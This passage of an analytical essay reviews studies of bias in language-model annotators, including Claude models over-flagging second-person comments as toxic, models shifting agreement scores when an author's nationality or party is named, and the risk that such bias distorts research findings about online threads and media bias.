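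That may well be true, but the study did not edit any articles, and its comparison with random text cannot establish it. Nearly every real case of authority bias mentions an authority, so a model that understood the definition but applied it too broadly would also make most of its mistakes on passages that mention experts. A more informative comparison would use passages that mention an expert but that the models did not mark.

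The instructions may also explain some of the errors. The prompts included only the one-line definitions, and the one for declinism omits the codebook's condition that the text must leave out the problems of the past. Even the annotators, who had the full codebook, applied different thresholds. One marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11.

An edit could separate these explanations. Suppose an article reports that "Professor Lund, a leading economist, warns that the tax will fail" and gives no reason. Adding a paragraph with Lund's data from 40 towns keeps the expert but supplies the missing reason, so a model should no longer flag the article. If the model's instructions contain the full definition and it still flags both versions, it is reacting to the expert.

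### The word "you"

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) edited their texts. They rebuilt the reply threads of the news comments that Borkan and colleagues had collected, which gave 1.25 million comments. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its crowd raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same question as the raters. The study also tested five smaller open language models and seven conventional classifiers, including Detoxify, which was trained on data from Jigsaw.

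The more often a harmless comment contained "you", "your" or a similar word, the more likely the models were to flag it.

| False positive rate (%) | No such word | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 12.1 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.5 | 51.5 |
| Detoxify | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| A single crowd rater | 5.9 | 10.0 |

Part of the gap between the Claude models and Detoxify comes from how many comments each one flags. Haiku flagged 22% of all comments and Sonnet 27%, while Yue and Vance set Detoxify's threshold so that it flagged as many as the crowd did. When they made the language models flag the same number, harmless comments with four or more of these words were still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as those with none. Detoxify's ratio was 3.2, and none of the other classifiers exceeded 2.4.

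People who write "you" may also be ruder, so the researchers changed the pronouns to test the effect of the word itself. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". The researchers made this edit in replies that fewer than a fifth of the raters had called toxic and that were at least two levels down in a thread. The share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%, and Sonnet's fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised Haiku's share from 9.8% to 14.6%, and moved the conventional classifiers' shares by between −0.6 and +2.7 percentage points. These are net changes, so the share of replies whose label flipped must be at least as large.

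The automatic edit sometimes produced bad grammar, such as "I bet them're wrong". As a check, Sonnet paraphrased each comment twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person.

Nobody rated the edited comments, and the edit does not always preserve the correct label. "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" insults the reader, while the version with "they" insults somebody else. No rater had called the original toxic, but many people would, as Haiku did. Insults that raters missed are unlikely to explain the whole effect, though. On four other collections, from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, Yue and Vance looked only at comments that annotators had not flagged and that Detoxify also scored as harmless. Haiku's false positive rate was 3.8 to 12.7 times as high for comments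 with three or more second-person words as for comments with none.

The edit also lowered the share of toxic comments that Haiku flagged, from 74.0% to 65.1%. Whether a comment addresses someone can still be relevant to whether it is toxic, because an attack on the reader may reasonably count as worse than one on an absent person. The word "you" can therefore affect the correct label without determining it, like "not" in a sentence pair.

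### False findings about online arguments

Researchers use toxicity labels to study how conversations develop, such as whether they get nastier as they go on. Replies address other people more often than opening comments do. In the news threads, 23% of harmless opening comments contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of harmless comments six or more levels down, so a model that over-flags "you" will make more mistakes deeper in a thread.

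Yue and Vance illustrate the effect with a simple case. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every depth, and a model catches 80% of those. It also wrongly flags 5% of harmless opening comments, and one percentage point more at each level d below them. The share of comments it flags is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.01d) = 0.125 + 0.009d

Toxicity appears to rise by 0.9 points per level, although it does not change at all.

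The real threads gave a similar result. The table compares three findings based on the crowd's labels with those based on labels from Haiku and Detoxify. Detoxify again flagged as many comments as the crowd did.

| Finding | Crowd | Haiku | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in toxic share per reply level (points) | −0.12 | +0.93 | +0.01 |
| Change in toxic share when a thread is twice as long (points) | +0.15 | +1.93 | +0.22 |
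| Risk that a reply is toxic after a toxic comment, relative to a non-toxic one | 2.39 | 1.80 | 2.70 |

The word "you" accounts for most of the first error. When the researchers rewrote every second-person comment in a 5% sample, Haiku's false rise shrank by two thirds and Sonnet's by 73%. The same edit removed 54% of Haiku's error on thread length. Haiku's high flag rate also contributes to that error. Flagging as many comments as Haiku does, but choosing those with the largest shares of toxic votes, gives a rise of 0.71 points instead of the crowd's 0.15. The same procedure gives a relative risk of 1.60, so the flag rate alone can explain why Haiku's relative risk is lower than the crowd's.

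Most attempts to improve the prompt made the false rise worse. In a rerun on the sample, Haiku's slope exceeded the crowd's by 1.24 points per level. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not by itself toxic added 0.26 points to that error, and letting it reason at length before answering added 0.83. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered raised the error among replies from 1.29 to 1.59. The best result came from asking Haiku for a score from 0 to 100 and flagging only as many comments as the crowd did, which left an error of 0.39.

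Checking a model's agreement with human labels would not have caught the problem, because kappa, the measure of agreement, reflects how many errors the model makes but not where in the threads they occur. Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt raised Haiku's kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but also increased the false rise by 0.29 points. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9, far better than any of the language models, could still produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

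The usual statistical correction fails for the same reason. It divides the measured slope by the model's recall minus its false positive rate, which is valid only if errors are equally common at every depth. For Haiku the divisor is about 0.46, so the correction increases a false rise of 0.93 to 2.02.

Their own remedy, Threadsafe, uses a model's scores to predict every label and then has people label a sample of the comments. A finding such as the slope is a weighted sum of labels, and Threadsafe estimates it as

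Σ bᵢpᵢ + Σ bᵢ(Zᵢ − pᵢ)/πᵢ

Here bᵢ is comment i's weight in the finding, pᵢ its predicted probability of being toxic, Zᵢ the human label and πᵢ the chance that the comment enters the sample. The first sum covers all comments and the second only those that people labelled. Dividing by πᵢ lets each labelled comment represent similar unlabelled ones, so the second sum cancels the prediction errors on average, even if the predictions are bad. In simulations, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rise, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change.

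The size of the problem varies with the setting. When Haiku answered each forum's own question, such as whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack, its false positive rate was 2.9 to 7.8 points higher for comments with "you", compared with 16.9 points for the news comments. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most turns address the other party, the false positive rate was no higher for turns with "you". Claude models were the only commercial language models in the study, so other companies' models may behave differently.

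### Changing only the source

Other experiments keep the text the same and change its stated author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model) write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, from vaccination to the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 1. They rated every statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with a different author named each time, such as "a person", "a person from China" or another language model.

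When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Naming "a person" as the author changed the averages only slightly. Naming "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's average by 6.2 points across all topics and by 24.4 points on Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza. On those three topics, Grok 2's average fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, but that change was not statistically significant.

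The study reports average scores but not flip rates. Since no score can fall by more than 100 points, DeepSeek must have lowered its score for at least 24% of the statements on those topics, and possibly for far more. Some scores fell sharply. For example, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

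Germani and Spitale suggest that the models' scores depend on whether a statement fits the views expected of its author, not on hostility to Chinese people. The same pattern appeared with an American author: Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal public healthcare fell from 0.95 to 0 when the stated author changed from "a person" to "a person from the USA". A model's explanation of its score may not describe the real cause, but the swap shows that the author's stated nationality caused the change, apart from any random variation between runs.

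Vallejo Vera and Driggers changed the party instead. They used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, labelled each statement's stance on immigration as positive, neutral or negative, once with no party named and once with each of four parties named. Naming the Greens raised the share of positive labels by 13.9 points, and naming the far-right Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9. Replacing the Greens with the Freedom Party must therefore change at least about 30% of the labels.

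Random variation cannot explain much of this, because each model labelled every version ten times and the Meta models gave almost the same labels each time. The models reacted to all four parties, while human coders in an earlier experiment had reacted less strongly to the Greens and the Freedom Party and had not reacted to the two centre parties.

Both experiments used models that are now old. *BAIT* and *"You" Is Not Toxic* tested newer ones, but neither changed the named source.

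### When the source is evidence

People also consider the source when they interpret a text, and they are often right to. A "modern and objective immigration policy" could mean almost anything, but if the Freedom Party promises one, it probably means tighter rules. A reader who wants to know what the party intends should use what they know about it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that the models were partly using relevant information. In the study by Sap and colleagues, annotators also read a tweet differently when they knew its likely dialect.

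Whether a text's source should affect the judgment depends on what is being judged. It should not affect a judgment of lexical bias, because "boasted" is just as slanted in one newspaper as in another. It also should not affect a judgment of whether an argument is right. An author's nationality has no bearing on whether Taiwan should be independent, although it might matter for a claim that relies on what the author witnessed. DeepSeek was asked whether it agreed with the statement, but its explanation was about whether a Chinese person would say it.

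Letting a model use the source of a text to label it is circular when the goal is to compare sources. Suppose a researcher has a model label 100 vague statements from the Greens and 100 from the Freedom Party to compare their policies. If just naming the party moves the labels by 30 points, the researcher would find a large difference even if both parties had published the same 100 sentences, and the model's existing associations with the parties would look like evidence from the manifestos.

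*Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses GPT models to label articles from major American publishers and then compares the publishers. One label is political lean, defined as how closely an article fits the views, policies or concerns of Republicans or Democrats. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have political biases of its own, which could influence the results.

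The model has to know which party supports which policy to judge an article's political lean, but it does not need to know the publisher's reputation. If it recognises an article as coming from Fox News and labels it Republican partly for that reason, the tool will confirm the reputation whatever the article contains. The tool's human reviewers check that the model's answers are reasonable without first labelling the articles themselves, so a reviewer who also associates Fox News with Republicans could easily approve such a label. Removing or swapping everything that identifies the publisher, and then labelling the article again, would show how much the reputation affects the label.

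*From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model assigned different tones to identical phrases depending on which politician they were about. Replacing the politicians with fictitious ones reduced the effect. That would work well for finding lexical bias, but a model judging political lean may need to know who the politicians are.

Germani and Spitale recommend running the same prompt with and without the source, in advice that Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, published alongside their study. If the answer changes, they write, the user has probably found a bias. But the change shows only that the source affected the answer. Users still have to decide whether it should have, and they can judge that more fairly before they see the results.
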